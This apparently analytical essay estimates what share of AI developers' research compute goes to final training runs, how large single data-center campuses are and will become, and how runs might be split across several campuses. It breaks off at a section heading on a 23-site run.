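Final training runs use a small part of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI used 9.6% of its research compute for them in 2024. They estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers.

| Developer | Period of spending | Release dates of models counted | Research compute | Part spent on final runs |
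|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A developer pays for most of a model's training months before releasing it. Denain and Wu therefore compare spending in each period with the models released in a period that begins and ends one quarter later. A quarter is a rough estimate of the delay. GPT-4.5, for example, probably finished training in September 2024 and came out in February 2025.

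### From FLOP to dollars

The companies' accounts don't list the cost of each final run. For most models, Denain and Wu estimate it from the size of the run:

**cost of a run = run size ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour**

Dividing a run's total FLOP by the FLOP a chip performs in an hour gives the number of chip-hours. For the Chinese developers, the study assumes Nvidia H800 chips with a 16-bit peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, 15% to 35% utilization in pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. The cost ranges from $1.2 million at the highest utilization and lowest price to $5.6 million at the lowest utilization and highest price.

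Denain and Wu combined these uncertainties by repeating the calculation 50,000 times, each time randomly drawing a price, a utilization and any unknown run sizes. Within each repetition, all models share the same price and utilization, because both depend largely on market conditions at the time. Errors in either therefore don't cancel out across models, which makes the final ranges wide.

MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's figure falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound, because the calculation removes Hailuo's training from the final runs but leaves its experiments in the research total.

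The research totals have gaps too. Z.ai's includes only the computing it bought from other companies, not its own servers, so the true fraction is probably below 12.3%. MiniMax's $141 million is supposed to cover twelve months, but by the figures given earlier it spent about $142 million in the last nine of those months. If its total is too low, the true fraction is below 22.6%.

### The largest run's part

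These percentages cover all the models a company released in the period, so the largest run's share is smaller. OpenAI's figure includes GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and several early reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's cost directly from its chips, because it had better evidence about the chips than about the FLOP. Some of it came from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona.

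The estimate assumes that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Middle values of 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. That is about 8% of OpenAI's research compute for the year.

The formula for run size uses the fraction of chips the run occupies while under way. GPT-4.5's run used 8% of the year's research compute in about a third of a year, so it used about 24% of research compute during those months.

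Counting chips gives a higher figure. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 384,000 H100e during 2024, so it was probably near 210,000 midway through GPT-4.5's training run. If 74% of the fleet was used for research, the run's 63,000 chips were about 40% of research compute.

The two results differ because of the price of compute. Dividing OpenAI's reported $6.8 billion bill by the hours its fleet could run gives about $3.60 per H100e-hour, much more than the $2.12 assumed for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI paid $3.60, the run took about 13% of its research compute for the year. If it paid closer to $2, its fleet must have been larger than estimated from the power figures, and the run took about 8%.

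### What uses the rest

Experiments take much of the remaining compute. Before a large run, developers test changes to the model, data and training method at small scale, then repeat the promising tests at larger scales to see whether the gains persist. If each test uses 1% as much compute as the final run, 900 tests use nine times as much as the run, so the run accounts for 10% of the total.

Developers also use research compute to generate training data and to train models that fail or that they never release. If a developer's largest run produced a model it never released, the study's figures would understate that run's share of research compute. Denain and Wu think the three companies probably released their largest models, or at least models built on the same base.

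Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between tests. Suppose final runs take 10% of research chip time at 35% utilization, and everything else averages 15% utilization. The final runs then do 21% of the useful arithmetic. The formula counts chips and applies utilization separately, so it should use the 10% share of chip time.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest class of models, after finding early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the chips allocated to Astra-class models in a set of RL workloads fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

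Both percentages can be right only if the other models were already using about three times as many chips as Astra. So the newest models were using only about a quarter of the compute in those workloads, although earlier restrictions had probably reduced their share.

AI agents that help with research are a fast-growing use of research compute. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, up from just over $600 in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 of AI a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

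We can't tell directly from these prices how many chips the agents use. As a rough estimate, suppose 2,000 researchers each use an average of $5,000 a day for 250 working days, or $2.5 billion a year in total. If the computing costs OpenAI half of what customers would pay, that use costs it $1.25 billion. OpenAI's computing bill for 2026 is expected to be $50 billion. If half of that goes to research, the agents would account for 5% of the $25 billion spent on research compute.

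That fraction could grow quickly. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. Three more doublings would bring the 5% in the example to 40%, unless OpenAI expanded its fleet or reduced the compute its agents need. Growth in agent use will have to slow soon, or agents will start to take compute from other research.

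### GPT-5, Grok 4 and the largest fleet

OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during 2025, but its main model that year, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to advances in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

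Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a model given $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could perform as well.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the methods to GPT-4.5, or increased GPT-5's post-training until the whole run was as large as GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, which take longer and cost more on larger models. OpenAI also needed a better model soon. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI saw it as "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

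OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $8 billion or $9 billion in 2025. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

By contrast, Grok 4, which xAI released a month before GPT-5, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, the most of any run in Epoch AI's list of key findings. A separate Epoch AI estimate, scaled up from what was known about Grok 3, puts the run at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. Together, the two estimates imply that the chips ran at 29% of their peak 8-bit speed, or 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. The 16-bit figure is above the usual range, so either xAI trained partly at 8 bits or one of the estimates is inaccurate.

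xAI's Colossus campus had more than 200,000 Nvidia chips, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*. If they were all H100s, Grok 4 took the equivalent of 51 days of work by the entire campus. Spread over three months, the run would have occupied 56% of the chips, and over six months 28%. OpenAI had roughly 800,000 H100e in mid-2025 if its fleet grew steadily, enough to do the same amount of work in less than two weeks.

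xAI could set aside so much of Colossus because it had few customers to serve. The same calculation works for the fleets at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100e for research and 30% of that for one run, the run would occupy about 260,000 H100e. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, could match it with 42% of its 620,000.

The largest run therefore may not come from the developer with the largest fleet. Multiplying the largest fleet by the typical fraction used for one run will tend to underestimate the largest run, because a smaller developer may use a much higher fraction. But a developer with spare chips won't necessarily use them for a large run. SpaceX, for example, later rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

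### Why the fraction might fall

Most recent Claude models came from runs that were small relative to Anthropic's computing capacity. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including RL, and that many used considerably less. At 30% utilization, the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 39 hours. Spread over 90 days, such a run would need about 21,000 H100e, less than 2% of the fleet.

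The cost of the largest known run has also grown more slowly than developers' compute spending. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, it rose about tenfold from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026, or roughly twofold a year. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. If the known runs are representative, the largest run's share of a leading developer's compute spending has fallen by a third to a half each year. But developers now disclose so little that the largest runs of 2026 may be missing from the data.

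Automated research could lower the fraction further by giving developers more ideas to test. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's compute had also grown, so this doesn't show that experiments were taking a larger fraction of it. OpenAI expects that compute may limit progress more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

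Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

**rate of software progress = constant × labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>**

Labor includes the work of both people and AI, and both need research compute to test their ideas. If agents quadruple labor and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.1. An extra chip used for experiments also becomes 2.1 times as valuable, and it stays more valuable than before until the compute for experiments has quadrupled too. This gives the developer a reason to use more chips for experiments, including some that could have gone to the final run.

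Another formula makes it harder to replace compute with labor. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a version in which even unlimited AI labor could speed up progress only about 30-fold if compute stayed fixed. The formulas differ in how far research can accelerate without more chips, but in both, more labor makes each chip used for experiments more valuable.

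There is some evidence that research is now paying off faster than larger runs. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

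METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50% after allowing for growth in research compute. On either estimate, most of the acceleration came from better or more plentiful research. Outsiders can't check this closely, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed.

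Dean's forecast of a shrinking share for training runs relies on similar growth in experiments.

### Why it might rise

A developer that already knows which methods work can skip many experiments. Companies behind the frontier can learn from published papers and rumors, or train on the output of leading models. Denain and Wu suggest that such companies should therefore spend a larger part of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this idea, and Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's 12.3% is much closer to OpenAI's figure, and three companies are too few to tell whether the idea is right.

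A leading developer might also settle on a method and scale it up. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute after eight months and be ten times as large after a year. The whole run would then be about 11 times its original size. Post-training gains that take little compute can keep runs small for only a short time, so Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

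Anthropic may have made a large bet of this kind with Claude Mythos. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much as Anthropic's Opus line, which suggests that it is about five times larger. He says Anthropic may have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount that it couldn't repeat every time.

Suppose Mythos used 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, ten times the limit that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. At 30% utilization over 90 days, the run would need about 214,000 H100e. That is 18% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, or 27% of its research compute if research got two-thirds of the fleet. A company whose typical run uses less than 2% of its chips could still occasionally do a run ten times that size.

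A developer could probably find the chips quickly, too. When OpenAI restricted Astra, most of the freed chips were running other models within a week. The same flexibility would let a developer concentrate its research compute on one run, provided the chips had suitable connections.

Competition can raise or lower the fraction. A developer that has fallen behind might risk an unusually large run, but a tight deadline can also lead a developer to choose a smaller one, as apparently happened with GPT-5.

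### The fraction in 2026 and 2030

Developers make such different choices that the typical run is a poor guide to the largest. GPT-4.5 is a better guide because OpenAI was trying to build a much larger model than its previous ones. It used 8% to 13% of a year's research compute, depending on the price OpenAI paid, so 11% is a reasonable central guess for the largest run. This guess assumes no trend up or down because the evidence for a falling fraction comes mostly from typical models and from incomplete data on the largest ones.

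If a run uses 11% of the year's research compute, a 130-day run at the end of 2026 would occupy about 30% of research compute while it was under way. A 200-day run in 2030 would occupy about 20%, because the work would be spread over more months. The figure for 2030 could be as low as 5% if experiments and agents take up most of the new chips, or as high as 45% if a developer concentrates its research compute on one proven method.

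## How large a single data-center campus can be

By the estimates above, a leading developer's largest run in late 2026 would use about 15% to 20% of its fleet, because research takes half to two-thirds of the fleet and the run takes 30% of research compute. But the fleet is spread across many sites, and a run can use only chips connected well enough to train one model together. Developers have mostly ensured this by keeping each run on one campus.

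Epoch AI's article *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates how fast those links have to be. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the updates for a model of only 560 million parameters in under a second, and the largest models have more than a trillion. The network ports on one rack of 72 Nvidia chips can carry almost 3,000 times as much data per second as that connection.

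A single campus also makes failures easier to handle. When a part breaks, engineers may have to stop the run, replace the part and resume from the last checkpoint. If the run spans several campuses, the long-distance links can fail too, and engineers have to coordinate checkpoints and restarts between sites. One campus is also the safer choice if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that need too much communication to be split between them.

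### The record so far

Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they have the same owner or operator and stand close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. The buildings may not be connected by a network, so Epoch AI's figures are an upper limit on the size of a campus in the sense used here. Analysts disagree about individual sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranked Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

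In September 2024 the largest AI data center was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100e. By May 2026 the record had reached about 760,000 H100e, according to a June 2026 Epoch AI study. The record had doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI has since changed its estimates for some of the record-holders.

| Date | Site and main user | H100e, June 2026 study | H100e, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
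| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (OpenAI and Microsoft) | 370,000 | 388,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 471,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 | 419,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 686,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 419,000 |

The largest correction is to Prometheus, a collection of tents, rented buildings and ordinary data centers in New Albany, Ohio. Many of the tents looked complete before they had power. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes infrared drone video from August that shows hot roof vents on only four of the six tents in one group. Another group looked finished, but its power plant wasn't running. Epoch AI now estimates that Prometheus reached 770,000 H100e only at the end of November. New Carlisle therefore kept the record until June, when SpaceXAI's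 Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100e.

By the end of November 2026, these were the five largest sites:

| Site | H100e | IT power (megawatts) | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1.18 million |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1.24 million |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 | 0.79 million |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | 676 | 1.14 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 | 1.21 million |

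The correction to Prometheus hardly affects the long-run trend, which is still 3.3-fold growth a year, from 100,000 to 1,475,000 H100e in a little over two years. But the estimates can change abruptly. A few days before the end of November, Epoch AI still put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e.

### Why compute has grown faster than power

A September 2026 study by Epoch AI found that the record for IT power has doubled only every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, compute per watt grows by a factor of 3.3 ÷ 2.3, or about 1.4, which matches the yearly efficiency gain for leading chips given earlier.

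The match is partly luck, because the site with the most power may not have the most compute. In late summer 2024, Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had the most power, 237 megawatts, but its older chips provided only 80,000 H100e, while Colossus 1 provided 100,000 H100e with 139 megawatts. In early November 2026, New Carlisle ranked first in power but third in compute, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newer ones.

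Both trends also rest on few observations, ten for compute and six for power. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and sizes within their likely errors, the estimated growth rate was mostly between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year for compute and between 1.5-fold and 2.9-fold for power.

### Projections for 2027 and 2028

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) published the first of these projections. The table compares them with the June 2026 study and the latest page for each site.

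| Site | November 2025 | June 2026 | Latest projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.4 million H100e in 2026 | 1.1 million in July 2026 | 1.8 million in February 2027 |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa (possibly Meta) | | 3.5 million in November 2027 | 2.3 million in late 2027 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | First phase in January 2028, 5 million when complete | 3.7 million in January 2028 | 4.1 million in January 2028 |
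| New Carlisle | | 1.7 million in March 2028 | 1.7 million in March 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (OpenAI and Microsoft) | 5 million by September 2027 | 0.9 million in February 2027 | 4.5 million in May 2028 |

Fairwater Wisconsin has been delayed the most. Its first building opened in April 2026, only a month later than Epoch AI had forecast, but the full campus is now expected eight months later than forecast and about 10% smaller. Microsoft changed the design of the second area. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) reports that in May crews were still grading the land for nine new buildings, and assumes they will take two years to build.

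The November 2025 release also listed five sites likely to pass 1 gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. Epoch AI's later estimates are for IT power. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives facility power as usually about 1.2 times IT power at Amazon's and Google's sites and 1.4 times elsewhere. After this conversion, New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene about four months late. Prometheus was still slightly below 1 gigawatt in November 2026, six months after its expected date. Fairwater Atlanta, which Epoch AI had called a borderline case, had less than 0.9 gigawatts when its last planned building opened.

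The size of the largest campus grows 3.3-fold a year, so if every large campus opened four months later than planned, the largest one at any given date would be about a third smaller.

Epoch AI has revised its projections for other reasons too. In April 2026 it cut its projection for Prometheus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e after an industry expert said six of the buildings were not part of the AI cluster, according to its *Changelog*. It made the Cedar Rapids cut in October, when it lowered the number of Nvidia Rubin chips it expected there, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

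The projected jump in 2028 depends heavily on better chips. Hyperion would provide 4.1 million H100e from 1.6 gigawatts of IT power. That is 2.5 million per gigawatt, about twice as many as Colossus 2 provides today. With chips only as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Hyperion would provide 1.9 million. New Carlisle would have more power than Hyperion but less than half its compute, because Amazon's chips are less efficient.

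The power of the largest campuses may grow more slowly than in the past. The three sites that Epoch AI expects to set power records in 2028 each have about half the power that the past trend predicts. From 2026 on, the planned sites imply growth of about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, since companies could still expand or speed up a site. But the delays it has recorded suggest that sites are more likely to open late than early.

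### Operating, permitted and announced capacity

Hyperion shows how widely measures of a campus's size can differ. In September 2026 it had no chips in operation. Epoch AI projected that it would have 1.6 gigawatts of IT power, based largely on Meta's request for 1.8 gigawatts from the grid and on Meta's construction schedule. The announced size is 5 gigawatts. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes, the projected power corresponds to 4.1 million H100e and the announced size to 12.7 million.

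Meta confirmed the expansion of its Louisiana data center on July 13, according to Axios' *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center* (2026). Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* says that the campus will have 5 gigawatts of IT capacity, and that seven new gas plants and three large batteries will help supply it. However, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026), last updated in September, had found no concrete evidence that this single site would reach 5 gigawatts.

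Permit applications and grid requests are better evidence than announcements because they cover specific equipment. For example, a data center usually needs an air-quality permit for its backup generators, which often have enough capacity to run the whole site. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) bases its power figure for New Carlisle's expansion on a permit application filed in May 2026, and its opening date on the 22 months Amazon needed to finish earlier buildings from a similar stage.

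But a request may cover only part of a plan. At Cedar Rapids, a developer requested 616 megawatts, about enough for the first phase, while the full plan needs more than twice that (Epoch AI, *QTS Cedar Rapids*, 2026). Companies can also change their plans. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put the added capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the neighboring 900-megawatt site, so Abilene will still have more chips, but OpenAI won't use them.

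An estimate of what a training run can use this year should count only operating capacity. For a run one or two years away, forecasters can reasonably estimate capacity from construction, permits and grid requests if they allow for delays of several months. A campus's announced final size is of little help in estimating its capacity in any particular year.

### Why one very large site is hard to power

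A 5-gigawatt campus is harder to supply than five 1-gigawatt campuses in different places. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support 1 gigawatt but that 5 gigawatts would "take some work". Epoch AI's article on decentralized training looked for gas power plants with spare capacity and found about 800 megawatts at the best location. Several smaller campuses could each draw on a different plant, while a very large one would soon need new power plants and power lines.

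Power transmission is one limit on the size of a campus. The highest-capacity lines in the United States carry about 6 to 7 gigawatts along one route over long distances, so a 10-gigawatt campus that relied on distant power plants would need at least two routes. China, India and the European Union have built high-voltage direct-current lines, some of which carry over 10 gigawatts.

The wait for a grid connection is another obstacle. Requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, and larger loads generally take longer. Utilities also worry about being left with the cost of lines and plants built for one enormous customer. If that customer goes bankrupt or needs less power, the utility may struggle to find another of that size in the same place. Meta addressed this concern in Louisiana by agreeing to pay the full cost of the infrastructure serving its campus during a 20-year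 contract. A younger company with less cash might not get the same terms.

A very large campus can also make the grid less stable if its power use suddenly rises or falls sharply. Ten gigawatts is more than some US states consume. Power use is fairly predictable during a training run but varies more when the chips switch to experiments or to serving users.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by generating their own power. When Epoch AI wrote its article, it knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. The Colossus sites now have a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The developers of OpenAI's Stargate sites are building a total of 6.8 gigawatts of generation, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Generating their own power shortens developers' wait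 for the grid, but the chips then can't start until the power plant does, as Meta found at Prometheus.

None of these obstacles sets a fixed maximum. Crusoe, which developed Abilene, says a 1.8-gigawatt campus it is building in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to seek as much power as they can get at each site and to split clusters of more than 10 gigawatts among sites of up to a few gigawatts each.

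### How much of a campus one run can use

Epoch AI warns that a developer won't necessarily use a whole data center for one training run. One reason is that several companies may share it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users. OpenAI and Microsoft probably share both Fairwater campuses, and outsiders don't know how they divide the chips. The largest campus in the world may therefore not allow the largest run. Abilene is smaller than Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists OpenAI as its only user.

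Companies also open campuses in stages, so a run that finishes when a campus is large may have started when it was much smaller. Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100e from October 2025, 556,000 from early April 2026 and 1,112,000 from mid-June. Suppose a 130-day run ended just as the last of these stages opened, and used every chip as soon as it was available. It would have had 278,000 H100e for 60 days and 556,000 for 70, an average of about 428,000, or 38% of the site's capacity when the run finished.

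Mixing chip generations causes smaller losses. In 2025 Colossus 1 had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and 30,000 GB200s. If every chip got the same amount of work, the GB200s would finish early and wait for the others. The campus would perform like 230,000 H100e instead of 276,000, a loss of about a sixth. Giving the faster chips more work avoids most of this loss but takes extra engineering. An analysis quoted in OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* nevertheless called Colossus 1 the largest single coherent cluster in operation, apart from Google's systems.

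The stages of Colossus 2 are more compatible because its first 110,000 chips are GB200s and the later ones are GB300s, which have the same 8-bit speed. The mix will matter more at New Carlisle, where more than half of the compute is likely to come from Trainium3 chips by 2028 and most of the rest from Trainium2 chips.

Meta's history suggests that developers have learned to use more of a cluster at once. In 2022 Meta had clusters of about 6,000 chips but trained on only 128 to 512 at a time, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. A year later its clusters had 16,000 to 24,000 chips, and it ran training jobs on 16,000, or at least two-thirds of a cluster. For a campus with one user, three-quarters of the operating chips seems a fair guess for the largest run, since some chips will be under repair, too new to use or busy with other work.

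### When a run outgrows its campus

A run fits on one campus if:

**concurrent share × developer's fleet ≤ the part of the largest campus that the run can use**

Dividing the capacity of each developer's largest known campus by that of its estimated fleet gives the largest share of the fleet that a training run on one campus could have used at once at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Largest known campus | H100e | Share of its fleet, if it used the whole campus |
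|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 1 or Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 45% |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 471,000 | 40% |
| OpenAI | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | 22% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Temple, Texas | 170,000 | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | New Albany, Ohio | 210,000 | 13% |

When New Carlisle was the largest campus, it had only about 3% of the world's operational compute. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had between 3% and 4%. The largest campus has therefore grown about as fast as the world's total, but some leading developers' fleets have grown faster than both.

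At the end of 2025, one campus was still enough for a run like the one estimated in the last section. OpenAI would have needed about 15% of its fleet, or 260,000 H100e. Three-quarters of Fairwater Atlanta was 290,000, although Microsoft may have been using some of it. Anthropic would have needed 20% of its fleet, or 240,000 H100e, and could have used about 350,000 at New Carlisle. Dean assigns 40% of a company's compute to training. A run using that share of OpenAI's fleet would have needed almost 700,000 H100e, far more than any campus then had.

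By the end of 2026, the largest training runs could approach the capacity of a single campus. If OpenAI's fleet reaches 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e, a run on 15% of it would need 0.8 to 1.0 million. Abilene has 1.02 million, so the run would fit only if OpenAI could use nearly the whole campus. Whether an Anthropic run would fit at New Carlisle depends on the size of Anthropic's fleet, which is uncertain. If the fleet is 2 to 2.7 million H100e, as the company's autumn accounts suggest, a run on 20% of it would need at most 540,000 and would fit. If the fleet is 5.2 million, as the 5-gigawatt plan implies, the run would need about a million and would not fit.

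The largest runs at both OpenAI and Anthropic will probably outgrow a single campus during 2027. OpenAI's plans imply a fleet of about 15 to 18 million H100e by the end of 2027. Even a run using 10% of that fleet, the central estimate for 2030, would need 1.5 to 1.8 million. The largest campuses OpenAI is likely to have before 2028 are Abilene and the first two buildings of Fairwater Wisconsin, which will have about 0.9 million. Anthropic's fleet should more than double in 2027, while New Carlisle will stay at 818,000 until 2028. Anthropic could rent more of Colossus 2, but SpaceX would have to take those chips from other users.

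Epoch AI's projection from past training runs points to the same period. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100e in late 2027. The largest campus at that time may be Cedar Rapids, with 2.3 million if it opens on time. Meta could be better placed than its rivals soon afterward, because Hyperion is due to have 4.1 million H100e in January 2028 and Meta will not have to share it.

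Larger campuses could let OpenAI train on one site again for a while in 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin is due to open in May, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects 3.6 million H100e at a campus 20 kilometers from Abilene. If OpenAI's fleet grows 2.5-fold a year after 2027, a run using 10% to 15% of it would need 2.1 to 3.8 million H100e when Fairwater Wisconsin opens. Three-quarters of Fairwater Wisconsin is 3.4 million H100e, enough for most of this range if Microsoft gave OpenAI the whole campus. If the opening slipped another eight months, the run would by then need 3.9 to 7.0 million H100e, and OpenAI would have to connect several campuses or settle for a smaller run.

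## Training one model across several campuses in step

When a run outgrows its largest campus, a developer can put a copy of the model on each of several campuses and train the copies together. The usual method is data parallelism. Each site processes a different part of the same batch of training data and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter so that the model predicts that part better. The sites then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies are identical when the next step begins.

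Training is synchronous if every site waits for this exchange before starting the next step. Apart from small rounding differences, the model learns what it would have learned from the same batches on one campus. The drawback is that every chip must wait for the slowest one. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, point out that a single chip running 10% slower than the others slows the entire run by 10%.

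Sites of different sizes can work together if the developer divides each batch in proportion to their computing power, so that they all finish at about the same time. In principle, the sites can also use different chips. Anthropic could give one part of each batch to its Amazon chips in Indiana and another to rented Nvidia chips in Memphis, although its engineers would have to make two very different kinds of chip produce closely matching results.

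Within each site, the chips also divide up the model itself, because a model with trillions of parameters is far too large for one chip. They exchange data many times in every step, so developers prefer to keep that traffic inside a site and send only the gradients over long distances.

### Latency, bandwidth and batch size

The time an exchange takes depends on the latency and the bandwidth of the links. Latency is the delay before data starts to arrive, and bandwidth is the amount that arrives each second after that. Light in optical fiber needs about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers. Laying more fiber increases bandwidth but doesn't reduce this delay. Each number in a gradient typically takes 16 bits, so:

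**exchange time = latency + (parameters × 16 bits ÷ bandwidth)**

With many sites, sending every gradient to one central site would overload its links. Ring all-reduce avoids this by arranging the sites in a ring. Each site cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are sites. Each piece travels around the ring, and each site adds its own numbers before passing it on. Once a piece includes every site's contribution, the total is passed along until all the sites have it. The pieces start at different sites and move at the same time, so every link stays busy. In the two-way version that Epoch AI uses, each link carries about one full copy of the gradient in each direction, however many sites there are.

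Whether the exchange slows training much depends on the length of each step:

**time per step = run length × tokens per batch ÷ total training tokens**

Larger batches mean fewer and longer steps, so the sites exchange gradients less often. But developers can't enlarge batches indefinitely. A gradient based on few tokens is a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve the gradient, so most of the compute used on them is wasted.

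Epoch AI relies on a 2025 study by Bergsma and colleagues, which found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Extending that rule to 2,000 trillion training tokens gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. *ScaleAcross Explorer*, a 2026 paper by Li, Golden and colleagues at Meta, gives a much lower figure for recent models, in the tens of millions of tokens. The two figures are compatible, because the rule gives about 95 million for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of data DeepSeek used for V3. However, the larger figure depends on the rule holding for over 100 times as much data.

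### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

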